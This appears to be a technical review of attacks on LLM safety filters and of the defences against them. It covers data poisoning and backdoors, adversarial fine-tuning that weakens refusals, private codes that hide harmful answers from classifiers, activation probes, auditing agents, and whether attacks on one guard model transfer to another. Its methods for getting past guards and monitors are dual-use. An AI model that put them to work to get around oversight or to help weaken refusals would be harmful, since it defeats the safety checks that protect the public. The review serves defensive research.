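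Draganov and colleagues also removed the fixed string. They instructed a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to ordinary questions. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining data looks like training in brevity, yet other models trained on it began to name the target as their favourite country. The cause is unknown, but they suggest that models may share associations from pretraining, so slight habits of wording could still point to the target.

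They tested filters that had far more information than a real defender would. One was an LLM judge that was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. No filter based on word counts or an LLM judge flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and they flagged similar shares of clean data. The attack succeeded 58% of the time when the team removed a random tenth of the data and 51% when the informed judge chose what to remove. These rates are averages over four targets and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped the attack for one of the four targets.

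*Insider Training*, an earlier preprint by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, reported that filters worked better when the poison included prompts that encouraged the model to talk about the target. That poison gave the filters a topic to find, which the later version does not.

The attack also works with a trigger. In one test, mentions of a politician led the model to favour a particular religion, and the backdoor survived the informed judge. The backdoor was also harder to find by questioning the finished model than poisoning without a trigger. When auditors asked about the model's preferences, their LLM judge flagged a problem in every test of a model poisoned without a trigger, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The same questions were much less effective at detecting models with the backdoor.

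This suggests a prompt injection risk but doesn't demonstrate it, because the planted behaviour was a preference and nobody has shown that such data can teach a model to obey injected instructions. The attacker also needs to control much of the dataset. In the main tests every example was poisoned, and in the test with a trigger half were. Someone who publishes an entire dataset could poison that much of it, but one annotator among hundreds could not.

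### Rewriting every example

If a filter cannot recognise poisoned examples, a developer can instead have an LLM rewrite the whole training set before fine-tuning, as Halloran and Bhatt (2026) do in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each example, their system first retrieves similar texts from a collection known to be harmless and gives them to the LLM as samples of safe phrasing.

They prove that, under their assumptions, adding these texts makes a harmless result more likely. If $c^+$ is what the rewriter reads with the retrieved texts and $c^-$ what it reads without them, then

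$$p(\text{harmless}\mid c^+) > p(\text{harmless}\mid c^-).$$

The inequality does not show how large the gain is or whether the trigger disappears. Experiments with five known backdoor attacks on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters tested both. The table compares rewriting with two other defences. CROW changes the training process to make backdoors harder to learn, and CleanGen checks for suspicious words while the finished model generates text. The times cover rewriting, training and testing for one attack on Llama 3.1 8B.

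| Defence | Average ASR | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with retrieved texts | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting with retrieved texts added 38.5% to the total time. The developer rewrites the data only once, whereas CleanGen slows every answer the model gives. In a separate test on a clean dataset, the models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly after rewriting, so the method did not seem to damage useful training data. Rewriting also helped against poison that weakens a model's refusals without a trigger, reducing the average share of harmful requests that the models answered from 69% to 31%.

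A success rate of 30.7% is still high for a backdoor, and a filter may do better on attacks like these. Filtering with DuoGuard left BadNets with a 17% success rate on Llama 3 8B, while rewriting left an average success rate of 44.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and judges. But if the poisoned data is openly harmful, deleting it is probably at least as good as rewriting it.

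Rewriting should be most useful against poison that filters miss, but Halloran and Bhatt did not test that kind. Draganov and colleagues came closer to testing it when they had an LLM paraphrase every answer in their poisoned data, which cut the attack's average success rate on the two OpenAI models from 58% to 36%. They call such reductions marginal, though this one lowered the success rate by more than a third. Paraphrasing only the answers leaves any trigger in the questions unchanged, and the version of their attack that used a trigger still worked.

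Nobody has tested rewriting against the injection backdoor. The backdoor's poisoned examples are already harmless, so a rewriter that aims only for safer text might leave them mostly unchanged. A rewriter that also checked whether each answer addressed the whole request could repair them, because the poisoned answers ignore one of the two instructions. The rewriter would also have to read the attacker's text, which exposes it to prompt injection, as it does the variant-writing model in *Rapid Poison*.

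## Adversarial fine-tuning against input and output filters

A customer of a fine-tuning service controls all the training data, unlike someone who poisons another developer's dataset. The customer uploads pairs of prompts and answers, and the provider trains a private copy of its model on them. Honest customers use these services to give a model a house style or teach it specialised knowledge.

An attacker with fine-tuning access can weaken the model's refusals, whereas a prompt can only try to get around them. The attacker can also teach the model things that its guard models have not been trained on.

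*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei et al., 2024) describes checks a provider can place around a fine-tuning service. The provider can screen the submitted data with a classifier before training. When the team uploaded openly harmful examples to OpenAI's service, the screen flagged 99% of them and OpenAI rejected the job. The provider can also mix examples of proper refusals into the training data and test whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests. Once the model is in use, the provider can run classifiers on its inputs and outputs.

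The need for such checks became clear in 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid a model's refusal training with ten examples. The examples were harmless in themselves but gave the model a new identity, and it then answered arbitrary harmful questions (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, 2025).

### Attacks that leave the answers readable

Several attacks since then have used training data that looks harmless. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, explain how they work with a simple decomposition. For a harmful request, let $R$ mean that the answer opens with a refusal and $H$ that the answer is harmful. Then

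$$P(H) = P(H\mid R)\,P(R) + P(H\mid \neg R)\,P(\neg R).$$

Llama 3 8B normally opens with a refusal 91% of the time. Otherwise, it gives a harmful answer 87% of the time. Two older attacks reduced the rate of opening refusals, $P(R)$, to 13% and 17% and left the other terms almost unchanged. A provider can counter these attacks by having the original model write the first sentence of each answer before the fine-tuned model takes over. This defence cut the attacks' success rate by 71% on average.

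Kazdan and colleagues instead raised $P(H\mid R)$, the chance that the model answers anyway after refusing, from 4% to 65%. Their fine-tuned model still opened with a refusal 86% of the time, so a safe first sentence gave little protection. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.2% of their training data, compared with 9.8% of the ordinary dataset they started from. The attack raised the share of harmful requests answered from 9% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 1% to 72% on Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI paid the team a bounty for reporting it.

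In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained models to be more susceptible to particular jailbreaks. They hid a small number of harmful examples in mostly harmless data, which got past the screening at OpenAI and at Amazon's cloud service. Google's Vertex AI service did not screen the data. The most effective version of the attack nearly reached the maximum harmfulness score on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A training job cost about $50 on average. Three of the four OpenAI models tested did about as well as before on a general knowledge test.

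Li, Wang and Li (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, planted a backdoor so that the finished model would pass its safety test, and reported attack success rates above 97% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They counted a request as successful if any of five answers was harmful, and the defences they tested did not include a filter during use.

The output filter is the main obstacle for all these attacks because the answers are still in ordinary language. A weak filter may not be enough. Kazdan and colleagues' attack still worked on 31% to 47% of requests to open models when Llama Guard 3 checked the answers. But Llama Guard 3 did poorly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests too, and a better classifier would probably stop many more answers.

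### A form of communication the filters cannot read

Halawi and colleagues got around the output filter too. They taught GPT-4 to exchange messages in a private code and used the same code for all the harmful training examples. Let $e$ turn ordinary text into the code, and let $a(q)$ be the answer that the model would give to $q$ if it never refused. The attacker wants a fine-tuned model $m'$ for which

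$$m'(e(q)) = e(a(q)), \qquad f_q(e(q)) < t_q, \qquad f_r(e(a(q))) < t_r.$$

The first condition is that the model can understand and answer in the code. The other two are that coded requests and coded answers pass the classifiers.

The resulting model complied with 99.4% of 520 harmful requests when they were written in the code but refused all of them when they were in plain English, so an ordinary safety test would have found nothing wrong. GPT-4 judged only 4.2% of the encoded answers harmful. The training data had also passed OpenAI's screen, so the attack got past all the checks Halawi and colleagues had described.

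Refusal training carried over poorly to the new code. Even before the model had trained on any harmful examples, it complied with 26% of harmful requests written in the code, compared with 2% of those in plain English.

Anthropic's exchange classifier detects a code by comparing the answer with the message that defined the code. A fine-tuned model needs no such message because it learned the code during training. Access to both the prompt and the answer does not help the classifier if it cannot decode either.

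The provider can still block text for looking strange, even if it cannot tell what the text means. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, found that a monitor for suspicious exchanges easily flagged the attacks of Halawi and colleagues, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decode the messages. They then built an attack that avoids strange text. Their fine-tuned model responds to a harmful multiple-choice question with one of several common, harmless replies, each standing for one answer, so the customer learns the answer from the model's choice of reply.

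Every exchange in this attack is harmless on its own, so no check that judges one exchange at a time can reliably detect it. However, a choice among four replies conveys only $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 3,000-letter set of instructions would take about 1,500 exchanges. That would be slow, and it would give batch-level monitoring many exchanges to examine.

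### The capability cost of evasion

A private code also makes the model's task harder, because it has to decode the request, reason about it and encode the answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this kind of loss as

$$\text{tax} = \frac{U_0 - U_1}{U_0},$$

where $U_0$ is the accuracy of the model without safeguards and $U_1$ its accuracy on the answers that a successful jailbreak obtains.

In *Trojan-Speak*, Sel, He and colleagues (2026) say that earlier attacks of this kind lowered models' scores on reasoning tests by more than 25%. Halawi and colleagues did not give such a figure, and the loss depends heavily on the test. When Sel and colleagues repeated the older attack on Claude Haiku 4.5, its score on a set of school science questions fell from 96.2% to 76.5%, a loss of 20%. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 65.7% to 29.1%, a loss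 of 56%. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, and the attacked model had lost nearly all its ability to answer these questions.

Smaller models do even worse. Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the code too poorly to answer much better than chance. *TrojanPraise* (2026) reports similar failures in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

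These losses somewhat reassured providers. An attacker seemed to have to choose between a capable model whose answers a filter could read and a model that evaded the filter but reasoned badly. Ordinary jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers had also made Claude Opus 4 less accurate, and an attacker who wants help making a weapon needs answers with few mistakes.

### Trojan-Speak

Sel and colleagues tested whether this drawback was unavoidable. Two of the team work at Anthropic and two others belonged to its fellowship programme. As in the earlier attack, the fine-tuned model and its user communicate in a form that text classifiers cannot read. Constitutional Classifiers also block text that merely looks encrypted, so the messages have to look like ordinary content as well. The main advance is that the model learns to reason in this form almost as well as in English.

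The team tested the attack on expert-written questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's bug bounty. They used a rubric to score each answer from 0 to 100% for completeness, accuracy and usefulness, and gave zero to any answer the classifiers blocked. Haiku 4.5 averaged 85.2% after the attack, about 95% of the 89.4% averaged by a version of Haiku without safety training. The older attack scored 27.3% on the same questions.

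These are average scores for the quality of the answers, not attack success rates, and nobody tried to follow the instructions. The classifiers barely reduced the scores because the hidden messages passed them almost every time, and guard models from two other developers did no better.

The table shows accuracy on three tests before and after the attack. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

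| Model | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.4% → 93.3% | 79.7% → 75.6% | 65.7% → 62.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.9% → 82.4% | 72.8% → 68.3% | 53.3% → 48.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.1% → 79.4% | 67.3% → 62.2% | 46.8% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.8% → 64.3% | 64.3% → 54.8% | 44.8% → 23.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.3% → 58.7% | 58.3% → 49.5% | 39.8% → 21.6% |

Haiku 4.5 kept 95% to 97% of its original scores. An appendix lists its GPQA Diamond score after fine-tuning as 57.8% instead of 62.6%, with no explanation for the difference. At 57.8%, Haiku kept 88% of its original score on that benchmark, still far more than under the older attack.

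In Sel and colleagues' own results, Qwen3 14B lost between 7% and 12%, depending on the test, which does not support their claim that models with at least 14 billion parameters lose less than 5%. The percentages also understate the damage to the smallest models. Qwen3 8B kept 53% of its GPQA score, but this left it at the 23.7% that guessing would give, so it had in effect lost all of the ability the test measures.

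Large models therefore lose much less capability than small ones. This is bad for providers because the models that could help most with a weapon are also the most able to learn a private form of communication. The older reassurance still holds for small models, but they were never the main concern.

Sel and colleagues measured capability mostly with questions that have short, checkable answers. The weapons questions require longer answers, and the high scores on them suggest that the ability extends to longer text. A long technical project with many rounds of correction would be a harder test, where small decoding errors might matter more.

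### What access the attack needs

In the threat model, the attacker has black-box access to a fine-tuning service. The provider runs Constitutional Classifiers on the training data, the attacker's requests and the model's answers. It discards any training example that the classifiers flag but doesn't close the attacker's account. A real provider could investigate a customer who submits many flagged examples.

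For the full attack, the attacker must also be able to supply a reward signal, which rates each of the model's answers during training. OpenAI has offered this kind of training, called reinforcement fine-tuning. Limiting a service to example answers would weaken the attack without stopping it. With examples alone, Haiku's score on the weapons questions levelled off at 55% to 65%, still about double the score of the older attack.

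Two further assumptions favour the attacker. The team developed the hidden form of communication by testing candidates against Anthropic's classifiers, and an outsider who did this on an ordinary account would trigger many flags. In the weapons test, the team also wrote the opening words of each answer to overcome occasional refusals. Not every service allows users to do this, and Sel and colleagues do not report how well the attack works without this help.

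It is also unclear who could carry out the attack on Haiku 4.5. Egler and colleagues cite a 2024 announcement that customers could fine-tune the older Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud service. Sel and colleagues name no public service that offers the necessary training for Haiku 4.5, and they acknowledge that the most capable models do not yet come with unrestricted fine-tuning. Their result is therefore better evidence of what would happen if a provider offered such a service than of a weakness that any customer can exploit now.

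An attacker could avoid all these obstacles by fine-tuning an open model, which has no provider to check the data. Sel and colleagues answer that closed models reach dangerous levels of ability months or more before open ones, and that running a very large open model requires expensive equipment. The first point seems stronger, since an attacker could rent the equipment. If the first point is right, attacks on fine-tuning services matter mainly for the few models well ahead of anything an attacker can download.

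### Why activation probes can still detect the content

A text classifier never learned the code, but the fine-tuned model has to understand a request to answer it. The request's meaning should therefore appear in the model's activations, where a probe can detect it.

Sel and colleagues trained probes on ordinary English, using questions related to biological weapons as harmful examples and general exam questions as harmless ones. They then tested the probes on text in the hidden form. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one:

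$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big).$$

A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.27 and 0.46, worse than guessing, on models that had not learned the hidden form, and between 0.97 and 0.99 on the fine-tuned models. The probes had never been trained on the hidden form, but they detected the subject once the model had learned that form.

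A provider could therefore use probes without knowing which code a customer had taught the model. The probes would also raise fewer false alarms, because they would not flag a coded message sent to a model that cannot decode it.

Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) had found something similar in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They tested probes on versions of Llama 3.1 70B that had learned seven codes. The probes detected 97% to 100% of harmful requests in each code, including codes absent from the probes' training data. OpenAI's moderation tool detected almost none. But a probe trained only on plain English did poorly on new codes. Adding examples from a single family of codes to its training data helped a great deal.

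This conflicts with Sel and colleagues' result, possibly because their probes used activations from every layer of the model, while the earlier study's probe used one layer at the last token of the request. The codes and models also differed. Nobody has compared the two designs on the same attack, so a provider would be wise to include coded examples in a probe's training data.

An AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 also does not show that a probe is ready for use. Sel and colleagues tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs. Anthropic's cascade with a probe refuses only about one real request in 2,000, a rate too low to measure with 100 harmless inputs. A probe that raised no false alarms in the test could still wrongly flag up to about 3% of harmless inputs.

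The more serious uncertainty is whether an attacker could train the model to hide its activations from the probe. Sel and colleagues tried three ways, and the AUC never fell below 0.97. That is encouraging, but three attempts by the team that proposed the defence are a limited test. Sel and colleagues also cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which altered activations reduced the detection rate of such monitors from 100% to 0%. A fine-tuning customer would probably find this harder without access to the probe's scores, but can train the network whose activations the probe uses, which someone writing a jailbreak prompt cannot do.

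Sel and colleagues expect Anthropic's cascade to struggle too, on the grounds that a text classifier makes the final decision, but they report no separate results for it. The cascade may do better than they expect if Anthropic runs the probe on each fine-tuned model, because the probe's score also counts towards that decision.

The fine-tuned model could also check its own coded messages, since it can read them. Halawi and colleagues' model correctly identified 99.2% of its answers as harmful. But the attacker could easily add training examples that teach the model to call everything safe, so a provider should not rely on this check.

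### Auditing a model before release

A provider can also look for an attack before releasing the model to the customer. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent reads the training data, questions the original and fine-tuned models, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. If the data uses a code, the agent can try to learn it and then ask harmful questions in it. A fixed safety test misses these attacks because its questions are all in plain English.

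Egler and colleagues ran the agent 20 times on each of eight attacks and five harmless jobs. With all its tools, it detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The attacks included both codes that Halawi and colleagues had used, but not Trojan-Speak, which came later.

The 1% false alarm rate is fragile because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. With a threshold high enough to avoid that alarm, the agent detected only 6.2% of attacks. Having a second agent review ten separate audits looks more dependable, as this setup detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms.

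False alarms matter because most customers are honest. If 10 of every 10,000 jobs were attacks, the single agent would catch about six of them and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs. Staff could review those 106 jobs by hand, but the provider could not automatically reject them all. Some of the false alarms in the study had a real basis, since ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

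The simplest protection is to limit who can fine-tune the strongest models. Halawi and colleagues suggest that providers could offer fine-tuning of models far more capable than any open one only to trusted partners, and monitor how they use it. OpenAI restricted GPT-4 fine-tuning in this way at the time of the study. The restriction would shut out some honest customers, but it would cover the closed models that attackers have the most to gain from.

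## Whether attacks transfer from one guard model to another

An attacker can hide most failed attempts from the provider by developing an attack against a proxy guard, but the finished attack must then transfer to the target. How often will an attack that gets past guard A also get past guard B unchanged?

Let $x$ be a harmful text and $x'$ the same text with the attack added. With scores $f$ and thresholds $t$ as before, the transfer rate from A to B is

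$$P\big(f_B(x') < t_B \;\big|\; f_A(x') < t_A \ \text{ and } \ f_B(x) \ge t_B\big).$$

This rate counts only texts that B would block without the attack, because a guard that already misses 40% of harmful texts will let through about 40% of attacked ones even if the attack has no effect on it. The rate also depends on how strict B's threshold is. No study discussed here reports exactly this rate, though some report similar measures.

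Several related results do not test whether an attack transfers from one guard to another. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) used a toolkit for automated string searches to find a single string that hides prompt injections from Llama Prompt Guard 2, a Meta classifier with only 86 million parameters. The search used 50 injections, and the string then worked on the vast majority of 1,953 others. This shows transfer across requests, but Ben-Tov and Sharif did not try the string on another guard. UK AISI's strings also worked on new questions, but the team ran a separate search for each company's classifier. The experiments with injections and adapted web pages moved attacks between the models that a guard would protect, with either no guard or the same guard in place. Nasr and colleagues beat 12 defences, but they chose and adapted an attack for each one.

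### The published results

Two further studies each tested one kind of attack on several guards. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) added text that imitates the layout in which a guard receives its task, so that the guard judged the wrong part of the message. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) altered harmless images to make guards block them, so a success in its row of the table is a blocked harmless image. Figures in brackets are success rates without the attack's strings.

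| Source guard | Target guard | Attack | Access to source | ASR on source | ASR on target | Target's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Vicuna and Guanaco models | GPT-3.5 | PRP string | White-box | Not given | 80–85% (8–19%) | Not given |
| Same four | Gemini Pro | PRP string | White-box | Not given | 59–67% (4–13%) | Not given |
| Same four | Llama 2 70B | PRP string | White-box | Not given | 53–66% (8–17%) | Not given |
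| Qwen3, simple prompt | Gemma 2, few-shot | STACK strings | White-box | Not given | 33% end to end (0%) | 15% for the pipeline |
| Anthropic's biology classifier | Llama Guard 4 | Trojan-Speak's coded answers | Black-box | 100% | 100% | Not given |
| Anthropic's biology classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | Trojan-Speak's coded answers | Black-box | 100% | 99.2% | Not given |
| Shieldstral | Llama Guard 3 1B | Imitated layout | Black-box | 71% | 84–100% | 15.8% |
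| Shieldstral | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Imitated layout | Black-box | 71% | At most 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard | Imitated layout | Black-box | 71% | 2–13% | 12.0% |
| Each of four image guards | The other three | Altered images | White-box | 75.6–85.9% | 0.7–3.7% | 0–0.4% |

The rows are hard to compare. STACK's 33% covers a whole pipeline, whereas the Trojan-Speak figures are for the guard alone. Kanwat counts only requests that the guard blocks without the attack, and this method is the closest to the definition above. The false positive rates also come from tests on very different material. Kanwat's harmless texts include many chosen because guards tend to block them by mistake, while Shi and colleagues began with images that one of their guards had already classed as safe.

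### What a string loses on a new guard

Mangaokar and colleagues built PRP strings on small open models and tried them on three guards they had no access to. The table gives the results for protected models with little or no refusal training. These models answer most harmful requests, so most of the change comes from the guard. The success rate was 74% to 88% with ordinary protected models and persuasive prompts.

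For one of the three guards, Llama 2 70B, Mangaokar and colleagues also built strings directly on the guard. Averaged over the three protected models, 11% of attacks succeeded without a string, 60% with a transferred string and 93% with a string built on the guard. Transferred strings therefore gave about 60% of the improvement that directly built strings gave.

A guard's record against ordinary attacks did not predict how well it would block the transferred strings. GPT-3.5 was the strictest of the three guards against persuasive prompts, letting through between 0% and 12% of them, so a provider that chose its guard by testing it on known jailbreaks would have chosen GPT-3.5. With the transferred strings, however, it let through 80% to 88%, at least as many as either of the other guards.

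These figures probably overstate transfer, partly because PRP's test for a harmful answer is loose. Mangaokar and colleagues also don't report testing a random string of the same length, so some of the effect may come from putting any strange text in front of an answer. The source and target guards probably received the same question in the same words, which makes transfer easier than it would be against a guard with its own instructions.

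STACK was a harder test of transfer because McKenzie and colleagues used a proxy from a different model family and gave it a much simpler prompt than the target's. The target's thresholds were also very strict. PRP's guards let an answer through if "harmless" was the more probable verdict, whereas the Gemma pipeline blocked any answer with a score above 0.011. A transferred string may lower a guard's score considerably and still leave it above such a threshold. Strict thresholds therefore protect against transfer as well as direct attacks, though they usually produce more false positives.

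The 33% also reflects failures unrelated to the guard, because STACK's parts interfere with one another. Even when built directly on this pipeline, STACK reached only 71%.

However, McKenzie and colleagues had some help that a real attacker would lack. To save time, they chose the best strings by trying them on the target's separate components. They say that an attacker could instead test pairs of strings on the whole pipeline. Ten candidates for each position, for example, would make 100 pairs. The attacker could spend more tries on the pairs that did well early on, so choosing a pair would not take a huge number of queries, but it would take more than the 40 rewordings per request that they count as the attack's only contact with the target.

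The position of the strings also mattered. Strings at the end of the answer transferred to the output classifier, but the team could not get strings at the beginning to transfer. The team had searched for strings to put at the end of the request, but these worked better at the beginning, probably because they distracted the protected model less there.

### Attacks that leave the guard nothing useful to judge

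A string search looks for a weakness in one guard, and the string it finds transfers only if other guards share that weakness. Trojan-Speak's coded answers depend much less on which guard is used. Sel and colleagues developed the code against Anthropic's classifier and then ran 1,280 coded answers through two guards from other developers. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of them, and Qwen3Guard flagged about ten.

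The code had got past a classifier trained to block text that merely looks encrypted, so guards with less of this training were unlikely to stop it. The attack might transfer less well in the other direction, from Llama Guard 4 to Anthropic's classifier, but nobody has reported testing this.

The result would be stronger if Sel and colleagues had reported, as a baseline, how many of the same answers the two guards catch in plain English. Llama Guard 4 also did poorly against persuasive prompts in McKenzie and colleagues' pipeline, so the 100% may partly reflect how much that guard misses anyway.

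Kanwat's attack leaves the harmful request in plain language. A guard receives its instructions and the text it must judge as one stream, so the attacker adds text that looks like a second task with a harmless passage to judge. The guard assesses the harmless passage and lets the whole message through. On Shieldstral, a guard model that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, this worked on all 75 requests in the first experiment, while a plain instruction to disregard the request worked on none. In a later test with 39 requests, the attack failed every time when the second passage was itself harmful, because the guard was judging that passage instead of the request.

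Kanwat then ran 52 versions of the attack on five guards, the broadest test of transfer between text guards so far. With a layout fitted to each guard and fixed before the final tests, the attack worked on all five, getting between 72% and 100% of requests through. But the text itself transferred unevenly. Shieldstral's layout and similar ones worked on Llama Guard 3 at least 84% of the time but mostly failed on Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, where only closer imitations of their own formats worked.

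The guards also failed for different reasons. Harmless text at the end of a message, without any imitated layout, got 41% of requests past Llama Guard 3 and 4% past Shieldstral. Google's ShieldGemma let through about as many requests when the second passage was harmful (84%) as when it was harmless (83%), so the extra text probably disrupted its classification whatever the content. An attack can therefore succeed on two guards by exploiting different weaknesses, and a fix for one may not help the other.

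Kanwat also trained Shieldstral to resist the attack. If $f_0$ is the original guard's score and a message $c$ consists of segments $s$, the retrained guard learns to give $c$ the score

$$\max\Big(f_0(c),\ \max_{s} f_0(s)\Big),$$

so that a harmless passage can no longer hide a harmful one. On versions of the attack absent from training, the success rate fell from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. False positives on ordinary text did not rise. Similar training on Llama Guard 3 cut the rate from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the guard then blocked 22.5% of harmless messages that contained the imitated layout with a harmless passage, up from 2.4%. The remedy therefore carries over to another guard, though each guard needs its own training and the side effects can be much worse.

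The repair failed against an attacker who could see the retrained guard's score. A search with up to 300 tries per request got 47 of 50 requests past the guard, mostly by putting the added text before the request, a position that was rare in training. For 26 of those 47, ordinary harmless text with no imitated layout was enough. Marking the boundaries of the untrusted text with special symbols that an attacker cannot write reduced the number of successful requests from 47 to 34. Kanwat ran these searches only on Shieldstral, so it is unknown whether the successful texts would work on other guards.

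### Three explanations of transfer

One possible explanation for transfer is that guards make similar mistakes when they share a base model or training data. PRP gives this some support. GPT-3.5 was the most affected of the three unseen guards, and Vicuna, one of the two model families used to build the strings, was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. But both Vicuna and the other family, Guanaco, were built from Meta's Llama models, and Llama 2 was the least affected. Gemini Pro, which has no obvious connection to either family, still let through well over half of the attacks. Shared origins may contribute to transfer, but they cannot be the main cause of all these results.

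A second explanation is that guards share weaknesses because they are all models that read text. Any guard that judges only the words will struggle with a code it has never learned, and any guard that receives instructions and untrusted text together may confuse the two. This explanation fits Trojan-Speak well and Kanwat's results in part. It might also explain why STACK's strings for the output classifier transferred only when placed at the end of the answer, if guards tend to give too much weight to whatever they read last. But PRP's strings transferred from the beginning, so this bias is at most a partial explanation.

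Researchers proposed a third explanation in 2025, which distinguishes attacks on a model's inputs from attacks on its internal representations. A simple case shows the reasoning. Suppose guard A turns a text into activations $h(x)$ and calculates its score from them as $g(h(x))$. Guard B has the same activations in rotated form, $Rh(x)$, and reverses the rotation before it calculates the score. The two guards then give every text the same score, so any text that gets past A also gets past B. Now suppose the attacker could add a vector $v$ directly to the activations. A's score would become $g(h(x)+v)$, but B's would become

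$$g\big(R^{-1}(Rh(x)+v)\big) = g\big(h(x)+R^{-1}v\big).$$

The same vector pushes B in a different direction and will usually have much less effect. On this view, attacks on inputs transfer to the extent that two guards classify texts the same way, while attacks on representations transfer only if the guards' activations are also arranged similarly.

The altered images transferred poorly, even though the same images can be given to other guards. Shi and colleagues chose each alteration mainly to bring the image close to a collection of unsafe images as represented by one guard's vision encoder, the component that turns an image into activations. They attribute the poor transfer to the other guards' different encoders.

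Their other results make this more plausible. The alterations were not especially fragile. At a lower strength than in the transfer test, compressing the images reduced the success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision only from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61.4%. Switching to another guard reduced the success rate far more than either change to the images. LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard come from the same project and have similar designs, yet images made for one almost never worked on the other. If the two share much of their training data, as seems likely, that was not enough for the attack to transfer.

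Shi and colleagues did not try an image on two guards with the same encoder, which would test the explanation directly. They also had no reason to improve transfer, because they imagine a company sabotaging a competitor's service, and such a company would want its own guard to be unaffected. An attacker who built each image on several encoders at once might do better than 3.7%.

The distinction is also less clear for text. Gradient-based searches also use the source guard's internals, yet PRP's strings still transferred. But a string must consist of ordinary tokens, whereas an image has hundreds of thousands of values that can be adjusted slightly, so an image attack probably has much more room to exploit details specific to one model.

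If the third explanation is right, activation probes should be harder than text classifiers to attack through a proxy. A probe reads the protected model's own activations, so an attacker would need that model or one that is internally similar. This is an inference, since none of these studies designed a text to fool one model's probe and then tested it on another's.

### Combining different guards

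Guards from different companies can share a weakness. A provider that ran Anthropic's classifier, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard together would have caught about 1% of Trojan-Speak's coded answers. Sel and colleagues' activation probes, which do not depend on how the text looks, did much better.

A second text guard can help a great deal against the imitated layout. Suppose a provider uses both Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard and blocks a message if either flags it. An attacker who uses Shieldstral's layout gets 71% of requests past Shieldstral but at most 13% past gpt-oss-safeguard, so at most 13% of the requests that both would normally block can get past the pair. Shieldstral blocked 6.7% of the harmless texts in the benchmark and gpt-oss-safeguard blocked 12.0%, so together they would block between 12.0% and 18.7%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

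The benefit would shrink if the attacker knew about both guards. The attacker can score candidate texts on several guards and keep those that do well on all of them, or try to put both layouts into one message. Kanwat did not test combinations. The closest evidence is STACK, whose two strings worked well separately but interfered with each other in the same prompt. Some interference is likely with two guards too, but the attacker can search for texts that avoid it.

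If a provider blocks a message when any guard flags it, harmful text is less likely to get through, but an attacker who wants harmless requests blocked needs to fool only one guard. Requiring two image guards to agree would mean that at most 3.7% of the altered images caused a wrongful block, compared with about 80% when only the targeted guard is used. But it would also let through every harmful request that only one of the guards detected. Most providers would probably accept the risk that attackers will get harmless requests blocked when the subject is something like biological weapons, though requiring agreement may be better for a service that edits holiday photographs.

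Fixed rules are another source of variety. Kanwat tried a filter that blocks any message containing known imitations of a guard's layout and sends the rest to Shieldstral. It stopped every style on its list but let through 23% of attacks in new styles, and nearly all the missed attacks were in languages the list did not cover. Yang's finding that rules and models mostly miss different things applies here. However, the combined system also blocked 59% of harmless text with a similar structure, such as forms and chat logs, so a provider whose customers paste in a lot of structured text could not use this rule.

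A provider can test a proposed combination of guards before deploying it. Shi and colleagues tested the adversarial images made for each guard on every other guard, and doing the same with text would show which pairs of guards fail on different attacks. The attacks should be adaptive and built against each guard in turn, because GPT-3.5's results against PRP show that ordinary jailbreaks reveal little about transfer. No published study has run this test on a large set of text guards with matched false positive rates.

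### Keeping a guard private

Mangaokar and colleagues conclude from PRP that keeping a guard closed may not be an effective defence. Two of the guards they beat without access were commercial models, and their results show that a provider cannot rely on secrecy. Secrecy still has some value, because the strings did much worse on Llama 2 when the attacker had no access to it.

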